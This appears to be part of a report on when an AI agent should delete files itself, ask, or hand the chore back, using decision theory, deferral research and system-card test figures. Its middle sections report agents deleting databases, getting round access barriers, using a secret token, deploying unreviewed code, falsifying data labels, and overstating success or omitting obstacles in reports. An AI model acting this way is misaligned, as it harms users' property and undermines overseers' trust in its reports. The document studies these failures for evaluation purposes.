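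A question bothers a user who doesn't want help less than an unwanted action would, but it is slower than acting when the user does want help. An agent that can ask therefore usually has two thresholds for how likely the user is to want help. Doing nothing is best below the lower threshold, asking is best between the two, and acting is best above the higher one. LookOut let users set both thresholds.

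The same formula gives the break-even gap for the installers. Here the uncertainty is whether the agent will delete only files the user wants gone. If a wrong deletion costs 5,000 dollars and a correct one saves 17 cents, the agent should act only if it is at least 99.997 percent sure. That allows about one mistake in 30,000, which is also the break-even gap for a user who never makes mistakes.

Horvitz was mainly concerned with uncertainty about what the user wanted, whereas the user with the full Downloads folder has said what they want. But when LookOut did nothing, the user carried on in Outlook by hand, much as the user here would if the agent handed the task back. The first of Horvitz's twelve design principles is that automation should offer genuine value over direct manipulation, meaning clicking and dragging things oneself. For a 30-second chore, that value may be only a few cents.

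A separate line of work began with programs that classify things, such as printed characters. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for deciding when such a program should reject a case instead of guessing. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains that, under this rule, the program should abstain when the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from rejecting the case.

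*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates Chow's threshold to a ratio. The numerator is the cost of rejecting minus the cost of a correct answer, and the denominator is the cost of an error minus the cost of a correct answer. For the installers, a correct deletion by the agent takes 10 seconds of the user's time, and rejecting the job takes 30. The 20-second difference is worth 17 cents. Divided by the 5,000 dollars that an error adds, this again gives 1 in 30,000.

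Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to rejecting a case, which amounts to assuming that whoever takes over is equally reliable on every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), object that people are better at some cases than others. For example, a program that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, may often be wrong about melanomas without pigment. If the doctor who would take over is even worse at those cases, the program should make the prediction despite its doubts. Madras and colleagues call their alternative "learning to defer" and prove that the older approach is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same for every case.

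*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the exact condition for deferring. If all errors are equally harmful, a program should defer whenever its chance of being right is no higher than the expert's. The paper also allows for a penalty each time the program consults the expert. The program should then defer only if its error rate exceeds the expert's by at least the penalty for consulting divided by the penalty for an error. This minimum difference is the break-even gap, with the user as the expert and the extra 20 seconds as the penalty for consulting.

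Madras and colleagues also found a limit to relying on the program's own confidence. In one of their simulations, the human decision-maker was unreliable for some groups of cases. A program that used only its own confidence to decide when to defer couldn't adjust to this, because its confidence didn't reflect where the person was unreliable. An agent that hands back every deletion it is unsure about has the same problem, since the files it finds confusing may confuse the user too.

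These methods don't fit a personal computer perfectly, because they learn from a record of the expert's past decisions, and an agent will rarely have a record of which files its user has deleted by mistake. Madras and colleagues suggest that data from many people could stand in for data on one, because people tend to make similar mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag note that an expert may also know things the program can't see. For example, the owner of the Downloads folder may remember that an archive with a meaningless name came from an accountant.

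Learning to defer also assumes that somebody will eventually decide every case, but a user who gets a task back may leave it undone. If a tidy folder is worth only 20 cents to the user, it isn't worth 30 seconds of work or an agent's 1-in-10,000 risk of a 5,000-dollar loss. Leaving the installers where they are is then the best choice, as it sometimes was for LookOut.

Recent work applies the same kind of comparison to language-model agents. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's approach with separate penalties for interrupting the user, asking questions, and carrying out or reversing a mistaken action. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trains a controller to predict how likely each action is to succeed, how much user interaction it will require, and how likely it is to cause a critical error. The controller then picks the action with the best combined score.

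*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has an agent ask a question only if the expected improvement in its final choice is worth more than the user's effort in answering. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 test conditions. In these tests, the agent could ask or act but couldn't hand the task back. The stakes also varied much less than they do with files, since a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal, while the harm from a lost lease is 30,000 times the benefit of delegating the deletion.

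### Whether some tasks are too small to delegate

If delegating a small chore gains the user so little, perhaps there should be a minimum task size for delegation. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a "complexity floor", below which the overhead of delegating can exceed the value of the task. They suggest "direct execution" for tasks that small, but give no number for the floor.

Direct execution may not mean doing the job by hand. Tomašev and colleagues are designing a system in which people and AI agents hire one another through formal contracts, but trivial tasks can skip the formalities. Having an agent delete one file on request, without bidding or certificates, might therefore count as direct execution too.

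Suppose writing the request, waiting and checking the result takes 40 seconds, and doing the job by hand takes 30. *E* is then negative, and doing it by hand is better if neither the agent nor the user ever makes a mistake. Delegation could still be worth the extra 10 seconds if the user were careless enough. If a mistake costs 5,000 dollars, the break-even calculation shows that the agent's error rate would have to be lower than the user's by more than about 1 in 60,000.

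Tomašev and colleagues propose a floor that covers only low-stakes tasks, so even a quick deletion may not fall below it. They want stricter safeguards for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database. They also want delegators to hand over only tasks whose outcomes they can verify precisely. A delegator can easily verify that a folder is empty, but not that it should have been emptied.

### Rare losses and files of unknown value

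The break-even gap is easy to calculate, but it is hard to know whether an agent is above or below it. To be 95 percent confident that an agent's error rate is below 1 in 30,000, a tester would need about 90,000 jobs in a row without a mistake. That number falls to about 900 for a rate of 1 in 300, and to about 250 for a rate of 1.2 percent. The rule therefore requires the most evidence for tasks that are quick for the user and permanent if they go wrong, which are also the tasks where doing them by hand looks most attractive.

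Chow's rule has the same weakness. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* points out that the rule is optimal only if the program knows the probabilities exactly, which it never does in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class when the estimates contain errors, and reports better results on satellite and aerial images. An agent could likewise require more certainty before deleting photographs than before deleting cache files, without knowing either error rate precisely.

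*Agents' Last Doubt* shows that simulating each option once can rank the options in the wrong order, because outcomes vary by chance. A deletion that goes wrong once in 1,000 attempts will almost always succeed in a single trial. Testers also can't simply multiply the error rates of the separate steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that errors at different steps are linked, partly because each step builds on the agent's earlier output. For example, an agent that has misidentified a folder is likely to misidentify it again when it checks.

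The cost of a mistake is just as uncertain, and the typical cost can be very different from the average. Suppose 99 in 100 wrong deletions cost 10 dollars each and the other one costs 100,000. The average is about 1,010 dollars, almost all of it from the rare disaster, and the break-even gap is about 1 in 6,000. An agent that used the typical cost of 10 dollars would calculate a gap of 1 in 60 and take about a hundred times too much risk.

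An average also treats one large loss as no worse than many small ones with the same total, but few people feel that way about their own property. Someone who insures a house knowingly pays more than the expected loss. A user who would pay twice the expected loss to avoid losing the lease has a break-even gap of 1 in 60,000 instead of 1 in 30,000. An ordinary price makes even less sense for the only photographs of a dead parent. The agent can apply the rule only once somebody has set the values to compare, and it may have little basis for setting them itself.

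An agent that doesn't know the value of each file can still work out how large a loss would justify leaving the task to the user. If the agent's error rate is higher than the user's by 1 in 10,000, saving the user 17 cents' worth of effort is worth the risk only if a mistake would cost less than about 1,700 dollars. Losing a folder of installers that the user can download again would clearly cost less than that, but losing a folder that also contains tax records may well cost more.

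The agent can often find out more before deciding. For example, it could list the contents of an unfamiliar archive in a second or two, and *Agents' Last Doubt* criticises agents for asking users for information they could get this way. The listing might show a printer driver or a folder of bank statements. It wouldn't show whether the user has other copies, which perhaps only the user knows, so asking about that is worthwhile if the answer could change what the agent does.

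### Repeated chores and users who can't take over

A risk that seems negligible once can become serious with repetition. Suppose a user clears the folder every week for ten years, and the agent loses something valuable once in 1,000 clean-ups. The chance of at least one such loss is about 41 percent. Delegating all 520 clean-ups saves the user 20 seconds each time, or slightly under three hours in total. At 30 dollars an hour, that time is worth 87 dollars, while the expected loss is 2,600 dollars.

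Repetition doesn't by itself change the break-even gap, because the expected losses and the time saved grow together. But adding up the runs makes clear what risk the user is accepting. Few people would worry about a 1-in-1,000 risk in a single run, though most would be put off by a 41 percent chance, over many runs, of losing something important to save three hours. Repeated runs may also share a cause of failure. If the agent saves a faulty clean-up script and runs it every week, the mistake will recur until somebody notices.

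For the company that provides the agent, the repetitions are spread over many people. Suppose a million users a day had the agent clear their folders, and its chance of making a $5,000 mistake was 1 in 30,000 higher than theirs. The extra losses would be about $167,000 a day, the same as the value of the time saved. But about 33 people a day would bear all of those losses, while everyone else gained time worth 17 cents each. The company could reasonably want a much safer agent before calling that a fair exchange.

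Some users need far more than 30 seconds to do the task by hand. Someone who has never sorted a folder by file type might need two and a half minutes with instructions, which raises the gap to about 1 in 4,300. Someone who finds a mouse painful to use might reasonably value the effort at 50 dollars, which would make the gap 1 percent. If a user can't do the job at all, *E* is in effect infinite and no error rate would justify handing the job back. The agent should then compare acting, asking and leaving the job undone.

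Huang and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a worker can spend only limited time and attention. The worker may then be unable to do the task by hand or to check the agent's work carefully, and so is pushed towards delegating with little or no checking. The people with the least choice about delegating may therefore also be the least able to catch the agent's mistakes. An agent that moves files to the trash, where they can be recovered, helps these people more than one that recommends a file manager they can't use.

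If the user is only away from the computer, the agent could make the list now and leave the deletion until the user gets home, since old installers do no harm in the meantime. If the disk is full and a backup is due to run in an hour, waiting could make the backup fail, and the agent would have a better case for deleting the files itself.

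## How often agents damage what they are given

Applying the break-even rule requires the agent's error rate. The closest published substitutes come from companies' tests of their own models, experiments on document editing, and users' reports. None of them measures how often an agent clearing a Downloads folder deletes the wrong file, but they give some idea of how high that rate could be and how little a clean test record proves.

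### OpenAI's workplace tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, describes the tests and risks of two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both models did about as well as September's GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developer and users intend), particularly on tests of agents' work. But they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. An agent that does this might say the folder is clean without mentioning two installers it couldn't delete.

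OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists Astra's results by type of harm. OpenAI gave its models computer and browser tasks in realistic workplace applications, including email, messaging, project management and sales software. It designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI tested each model with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of written instructions on when the agent must stop and get the user's approval, such as before a purchase. Users get the policy by default.

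| Outcome (percent) | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Service disruption | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1 | 4.3 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
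| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9 | 1.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Weakened security | 8.1 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Getting round a restriction | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the Codex deletions in July, took a destructive action in about 3 percent of tests when it had no policy to follow. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, did so in 2.4 percent of tests, and Astra in none. These rates must be far higher than those for ordinary chores, because OpenAI designed the tests to be confusing and few people's folders are as confusing. The tests also took place mostly in office applications, so they provide little evidence about badly written shell commands like the ones that emptied several users' home folders.

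Destruction was one of the rarer harms even for Sol, which was about thirteen times as likely to make an unauthorised transaction. Sol's transaction rate of 38.0 percent is higher than its overall rate of 18.8 percent, so OpenAI must have calculated the transaction rate over only some of the tasks, presumably those in which the agent could spend money. The destructive-action rate probably covers a subset too, in which case Astra's 0.0 percent is based on fewer tests than the whole exercise contained.

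### What the confirmation policy changed

With the policy, a page of instructions about when to ask, destructive actions fell to 0.0 percent for all three GPT-5.6 models. In these tests, the policy seems to have prevented as many deletions as a new generation of model did. Sol's overall rate of misaligned outcomes fell by more than half, and its unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 percent.

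The policy made much less difference to Astra, whose overall rate fell from 3.4 to 3.0 percent. OpenAI trains Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow such policies, so the model may pause at the right moments even without the written rules. Perhaps the remaining mistakes occur when the agent sees no reason to ask.

These results favour asking over handing the task back, at least for a model like Sol, but they leave out some drawbacks of asking. The table counts only harmful outcomes, not needless pauses, so an agent that asked before every click would get a perfect score. A test run in which the agent stops for approval also presumably ends well, whereas a real user might glance at the list and approve the wrong deletion.

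A few of the rates went up when OpenAI added the policy. Astra's service disruptions rose from 0.0 to 0.3 percent and Sol's from 0.8 to 1.0 percent. These increases are probably due to chance, since an instruction to ask first seems unlikely to make an agent disrupt more services. If so, Astra was already capable of disrupting a service and just didn't happen to do it in the first set of tests. It may also be capable of destructive actions, despite its rate of 0.0 percent for those.

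### The rule of three

Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake with probability *r* on each job. The chance that it completes *n* independent jobs without making that mistake is (1 − *r*)^*n*. A tester who has seen no mistakes can work out how large *r* would have to be for such a clean record to be surprising, which by convention means a chance of 5 percent or less:

(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *r*) ≈ −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is very close to −*r*, so:

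*r* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean trials, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3 percent, and after 1,000 that it is below 0.3 percent. The figure of 90,000 trials for the Downloads folder comes from the same rule, since 3 divided by 90,000 is 1 in 30,000. A single mistake raises the 3 to about 4.7, and the tester would then need about 142,000 trials to support the same conclusion.

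The rule gives an upper limit, which can be far above the true rate. An agent that makes no mistakes in 100 trials might still go wrong once in 50 jobs or once in 50 million, and 100 trials are too few to tell which.

OpenAI doesn't publish the number of runs behind its workplace percentages. If every model had the same number of runs testing for destructive actions, the smallest number that fits the published figures is 170, with five failures for Sol and four each for Terra and Luna. Much larger numbers would also fit. With 170 runs, Astra's record of no failures would put its failure rate below about 1.8 percent, or 1 in 57, in tasks like these. With more than 2,000 runs, Astra could have failed once and still scored 0.0 percent, because one failure in 2,001 rounds down to that figure.

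Comparing two models takes less evidence than proving that one is safe. Even in the smallest case, if Sol and Astra were equally reliable, all five failures would be Sol's only about 3 times in 100, so Astra is probably more reliable than Sol. Showing whether Astra can be trusted with the only copy of a lease would take about 90,000 runs, far more than 170.

In September OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and can start work without a new request. To test them, OpenAI planted misleading hints that encouraged inappropriate actions, and observed a misalignment rate of "0.00% across 151 tasks". That is too few tasks to justify two decimal places. By the rule of three, the true rate on such tasks could still be as high as 2 percent.

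Another of OpenAI's test results shows how a small sample can miss a real problem. Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had an 84 percent chance of finding no falsified labels. A sample of 100 was enough to reveal the problem in GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified labels in 36 of its 100 runs.

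### Why 90,000 trials may not be enough

The rule of three works only if the trials are independent, which is often doubtful. OpenAI sent dots 100 batches of 500 emails, each including 166 malicious messages that tried to make the agent disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attacks worked. If each attack counts as a separate trial, the success rate is below about 1 in 5,500. But the attacks in each batch reached the same agent in the same session, and an automated attacker wrote them all. If only the batches count as trials, the upper limit is 3 percent per batch. A fair estimate of the limit is somewhere between these, but nobody can calculate it from the totals.

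Deletions raise the same difficulty. Having an agent clear one simulated folder 90,000 times shows only that it can handle that folder. Running the jobs would be easy, because testers can copy the agent, and 100 copies working at a minute per job would finish in 15 hours. Producing 90,000 folders that differ in the ways real ones do would take much longer, and a tester who had never heard of Windows junctions wouldn't think to include one.

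Testers can run fewer trials if they concentrate on hard cases. Suppose that one Downloads folder in 100 contains something confusing, such as a valuable archive with a meaningless name, and that the agent never makes a mistake with the other 99. A thousand clean trials on confusing folders would put the error rate for those folders below 0.3 percent, and the overall rate below about 1 in 33,000. This is one good reason for the adversarial design of OpenAI's tests. However, the method works only if testers know how common the hard cases are and the easy ones are in fact safe, and several of the reported losses began with a job that looked easy.

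Developers also replace their models quickly. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and the card for GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, about eleven weeks later. A clean record for the first model is decent evidence about the second, but trials of the first can't be counted as if they were trials of the second.

Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI similarly clarified that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The clarification was about its tests of whether models obey restrictions, including one in which Astra never attacked a decoy that Sol attacked more than half the time. The same caution applies to deletions.

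### Simulated coding work

OpenAI's largest test comes closer to ordinary use because it drew on 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. OpenAI removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each generate a new one. A language model simulated the tools, so no real files were at risk. When a judging model compared an original with a simulated version, it mistook the simulated one for the original 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the simulations were perfect.

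An automated monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI defines level 3 as actions that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Astra received 34 level 3 flags, about 1 in every 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73, about 1 in 740. Neither reached level 4, which OpenAI reserves for steps in a broader misaligned plan. These counts are small, so chance alone could put Astra's long-run rate anywhere between about 1 in 1,100 and 1 in 2,300.

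The monitor looks for eleven kinds of misbehaviour, so only some of those flags can be for deletions. None of the four examples that OpenAI describes for Astra involves lost data. In one, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a script so that it could deploy unreviewed code. Even if there had been no deletions among the 54,218 tasks, the rule of three would only put the rate below about 1 in 18,000. This is by far the biggest of these tests, and that limit is still not low enough for the Downloads example.

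If the rate were as high as 1 in 1,600, the break-even gap would imply that a user who never made mistakes should let the agent delete installers when nearly all losses are recoverable, and delete them by hand otherwise. But OpenAI regards these results mainly as a signal about risks inside the company. Its engineers' tasks differ from other people's, and a monitor can miss a harmful action or flag a harmless one.

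Milder misbehaviour was much more common. Astra received a level 1 or 2 flag in 13.62 percent of tasks and Sol in 19.46 percent, often for overstating confidence or success. An agent's report that a deletion went well may therefore be overstated too.

Models sometimes suspect that they are being tested, which could make the results misleading. Astra expressed this suspicion in its written reasoning in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had expressed suspicion, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, so these expressed suspicions don't explain its lead. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down. Mowshowitz argues that tests will become more misleading over time, and that similar scores from a newer model are therefore a sign that it behaves worse. Suspicion could also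 make test results look worse than they should. OpenAI notes that a model might behave carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment, and that mistake could do a lot of damage on somebody's real computer.

### Obstacles and long sessions

At PocketOS, the agent deleted the production database after it ran into credentials that didn't match. In OpenAI's tests of "respecting warnings", an agent meets a similar barrier, such as an access-denied error, and should accept it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round in 64 percent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra in 19 percent. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without the safeguards that protect its products. Still, 19 percent is well above the zeros elsewhere in the card, and an agent that tries to get round a barrier can turn a harmless job into a destructive one.

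Agents also lose track of what they may do as a session grows longer. OpenAI gave dots an opening task, five or ten related tasks, and then a final one, all in the same environment. The agent's permissions often changed between tasks without notice, so it had to infer them from records and context. OpenAI flagged moderate overreach, such as editing a shared document or carrying information from one task into another, in 8.6 percent of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7 percent with ten. There were no severe breaches. Asking an agent to clear the Downloads folder after many other requests may therefore be riskier than asking it in a new session.

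### Anthropic's figures for Mythos

*An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, attempted destructive behaviour at a rate of 0.3 percent in tests focused on production systems. It adds that Mythos was less destructive in Claude Code than Opus 4.6, the model that deleted the PocketOS database.

This figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because it counts attempts and OpenAI's counts outcomes. Some of the attempts would presumably have failed or met a permission prompt, and each company wrote its own tasks. But one of the strongest models of last spring still tried something destructive in about one in 330 test cases. For a mistake that costs 5,000 dollars and can't be undone, that rate would be about 90 times the break-even gap.

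### Damage from editing

An agent can ruin a file by saving a worse version over a good one. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of 310 sets of working documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The main documents are real, come from the web and run roughly 1,500 to 4,000 words. Each set also contains related material that is irrelevant to the task, as a real folder would.

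Checking an edit normally requires someone to write a correct version to compare it with. Laban and colleagues avoid this by asking for every edit and then for its reverse. In one example, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. The model does each step in a new session, so it can't refer back to the original. The researchers chained ten of these round trips, for a total of twenty edits.

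The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each field because general measures of similarity missed important changes. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40 percent of the score, the steps for 40 percent and the tips for 20 percent. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, but writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams does not affect it.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 10 edits | Score after 20 edits |
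|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

After twenty edits, the three best models had lost an average of 25 percent of the content, and the average across all nineteen models was 50 percent. For a small chore, the loss after a single edit and its reverse is more relevant, and for the best models it was between 3 and 6 percent. These figures measure how much content was lost, not how likely a mistake was. Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse but severe, so an agent may do no harm in a typical edit but occasionally drop a whole block of entries without telling the user.

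The damage also slows down. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 13.4 points over the first ten edits and 5.7 over the next ten. Most sets of documents had fewer than ten kinds of edit, so the researchers had to repeat some, and repeating an edit can't delete a column of figures it has already deleted. Multiplying the early losses would therefore overstate the damage in a very long session.

Python code was the only field in which most models met the researchers' standard for being ready for delegated work, a score of at least 98 percent after twenty edits. Seventeen of the nineteen models met it there. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met it in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models did worst with ordinary prose and specialised formats. A programmer who has watched an agent edit code for months without trouble may therefore trust it too much with the family accounts.

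When Laban and colleagues gave four of the models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, their scores fell by a further 6 points on average. GPT 5.4 dropped less, from 71.5 to 68.3. The models called tools 8 to 12 times per task, which gave them two to five times as much text to read. They also usually rewrote the whole file, though they could have used search and replace to change only part of it. The researchers tested a basic set-up and left more sophisticated ones to future work.

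DELEGATE-52 also excludes any task that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet. Clearing a Downloads folder is much closer to those excluded tasks, because the agent chooses files by name and type and never has to reproduce their contents. The losses in DELEGATE-52 therefore apply to chores like merging two address lists or reformatting a budget, but would badly overstate the risk of deleting installers.

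Newer models probably lose less. After twenty edits, GPT 5 scored 48.3, GPT 5.1 scored 60.5, GPT 5.2 scored 66.1 and GPT 5.4 scored 71.5, and OpenAI has released several generations since. But the scores compare each model with a perfect copy, not with a person doing the same edits. Someone who split and merged a ledger ten times by hand would surely lose a few entries too. Deciding who should do the editing requires comparing the two error rates, and DELEGATE-52 measures only the models'.

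### What users report and what they notice

Tests include only the situations that somebody thought of. Users' complaints come from real work, but they are a poor guide to how often agents fail. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 Reddit posts, of which 4,367 (about 2.7 percent) described at least one failure of delegation. That is a share of posts, not of jobs, and it can't be used as a failure rate because many of the posts are about something else and people rarely post to say that an agent cleared a folder correctly.

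A language model sorted the posts into 23 kinds of failure, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 95. The model's labels were right about 95 percent of the time, but it found only 66 percent of the failures that the researchers identified. It may have missed a larger share across the full eighteen months of complaints, since 70 of the 95 posts were sampled because the model had already found a failure in them. The other 25 were chosen at random.

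The model's hit rate also varied by label, from 62 to 100 percent. This affects the comparison between acting without asking (under-escalation), with 276 reports, and asking needlessly (over-escalation), with 81. These counts give a ratio of 3.4 to 1, but differences in the hit rate alone could put the real ratio among the posts anywhere from about 2 to 1 to about 5.5 to 1. Under-escalation would still be more common among the posts, though not necessarily in practice.

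Mittal and colleagues also left out failures of pure ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem, because they wanted to study conduct. An agent that deletes a folder without permission belongs in their collection. It is less clear whether an agent that had permission to delete one folder but mistyped its name belongs there too. That kind of error is the one that matters most for a chore the user has clearly authorised.

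To find out how common the failures are, the researchers asked 73 experienced users of agents about concrete scenarios, because people tended to forget many failures when they had to recall them unaided. One of the most common experiences was an agent that kept running, using up time and computing power, without making progress. The least common was an agent that exposed sensitive information. Wasted time is the milder of these two harms, but it still matters in deciding whether an agent should decline a task, since the agent can spend ten minutes going in circles on a chore the user could have done by hand in thirty seconds.

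The study's most worrying result for destructive chores is that participants thought the failures they rated most severe were also the hardest to notice. In the earlier comparison of acting, asking and handing back, asking for confirmation was worthwhile only if the user would catch a good share of the agent's mistakes. If users catch nine in ten trivial mistakes but only three in ten serious ones, a single figure of 80 percent would be too generous. Almost all of the expected loss comes from the serious mistakes, so the lower rate should count for more.

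These were opinions about scenarios, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone caught a mistake. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible. Experience may teach people what to look for, but people can also only report the failures they noticed. This makes hidden failures seem rarer than they are. A user whose agent deleted their lease last month, and who won't look for it until they move out, would have reported no failure.

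## How often people make the same mistakes by hand

The earlier calculations assumed that the user loses something valuable once in 10,000 or 20,000 jobs, but those figures were only illustrations. Researchers have measured human error mostly in nuclear plants, software companies and spreadsheet experiments. Their results suggest that people get single actions wrong far more often than once in 10,000, although many wrong actions do no harm.

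### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason gave the study of human error its usual terms. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* defines a slip or lapse as a departure from what the person currently intends, and a mistake as a departure from a suitable route to the goal. A user who means to delete an installer but clicks on the lease in the next row has slipped. If the user meant to move the lease somewhere safe first and forgot, that is a lapse. A user who deletes the lease, wrongly believing that the landlord has a copy, has made a mistake, because the action went as planned but the plan was wrong.

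People are prone to slips in practised actions because they pay little attention while doing them. Course notes from Calvin University describe "capture errors", in which someone starts a less common sequence of actions but slips into a more frequent one, such as leaving home for another destination and walking to school instead. Similarly, someone who always empties the trash after clearing a folder may do so out of habit before checking what is in the trash.

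Lecture slides from the University of Alberta advise designers to ask for confirmation of dangerous actions, but not to overdo it. A confirmation box can catch a slip if the user reads it, but it does little to prevent a mistake, because a user who wrongly believes the landlord has a copy will still click yes.

People who clear their own folders know things about the files that an agent may not, such as which ones matter. That knowledge should protect them from many mistakes, but not from slips like clicking on the wrong file, so handing the job back to them still carries some risk.

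### Error rates from nuclear plants

The best-known method for estimating human error is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces it to a paper Alan Swain presented in 1962. Swain and his colleagues collected data mainly to make the assembly of nuclear weapons more reliable, then adapted the method to nuclear power. Swain and Guttmann published the finished version in 1983 in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*.

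An analyst using THERP splits a task into steps and looks up the probability of an error at each one. The analyst adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress, then combines them, allowing for errors that somebody notices and corrects. According to Boring, the error probabilities for skilled actions in this kind of analysis usually range from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

Hanover College's course notes from 2000, *PSY 330 Human Factors*, reproduce some of Swain and Guttmann's earlier values, including a 3 in 1,000 chance of choosing the wrong control from a group of identical, labelled ones. Choosing from a list of file names is fairly similar. At that rate, a user who picked out fourteen installers one by one would have about a 4 percent chance of making at least one wrong choice. Sorting by type and selecting the whole block takes fewer actions and should be safer.

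With most wrong selections, the user wouldn't lose anything important. Suppose that one in twenty of the other files is irreplaceable and that the user immediately notices half of the wrong selections. The 4 percent then becomes about 1 job in 1,000 in which the user deletes something irreplaceable, before counting anything they recover from the trash.

These probabilities are rough. The handbook gives a range around each estimate, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for some tasks estimated at 3 in 1,000. Boring explains that data on rare, serious events were scarce, so analysts often relied on expert judgement and applied results outside the settings that produced them. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later collected data for a newer method, it still included expert judgement as well as records from plants, simulators and experiments. The German reactor-safety organisation GRS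 compared 79 THERP items with operating experience and found good agreement overall. But that evidence comes from trained power-plant staff, who probably pay more attention than someone tidying files on a laptop.

Jerry Williams proposed a quicker method, HEART (the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), in the mid-1980s. An analyst assigns the whole task to one of nine types, each with a basic error probability, and multiplies that probability by factors for adverse conditions. The basic probability is 4 in 10,000 for a completely familiar, well-designed task that someone does several times an hour. It is 2 in 100 for a rapid, highly practised task that requires little skill, and 9 in 100 for a fairly routine task done quickly or with scant attention. Any of these descriptions could fit deleting files, and the highest probability is 225 times the lowest, so the estimate depends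 heavily on which one the analyst picks.

The multipliers come from Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*. Time pressure can raise the error rate by a factor of up to 11 and distraction by up to 4. People are about 2.4 times as error-prone at three in the morning as at four in the afternoon. If a condition applies only partly, the analyst scales it down:

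multiplier = (maximum − 1) × share that applies + 1

Someone under half the maximum time pressure would therefore make errors about six times as often.

Bell and Williams reviewed about 25,000 papers and abstracts and found 180 that met their standard of evidence. They kept 32 of the original 38 conditions unchanged, in some cases because they found no evidence against them, which is weaker than confirmation. Williams's consultancy paid for part of the work. The method is probably more useful for comparing two ways of doing a job than for predicting how often either will fail.

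### Error rates in spreadsheets

Spreadsheets are much closer to ordinary computer work. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that people make about 1 to 5 errors per 100 simple but nontrivial actions, such as writing a line of a program or calculating a figure. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone got an average of 3.9 percent of spreadsheet cells wrong. At that rate, a chain of 25 calculations has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one error. Auditors and other inspectors who examined 85 working spreadsheets found errors in 94 percent of them.

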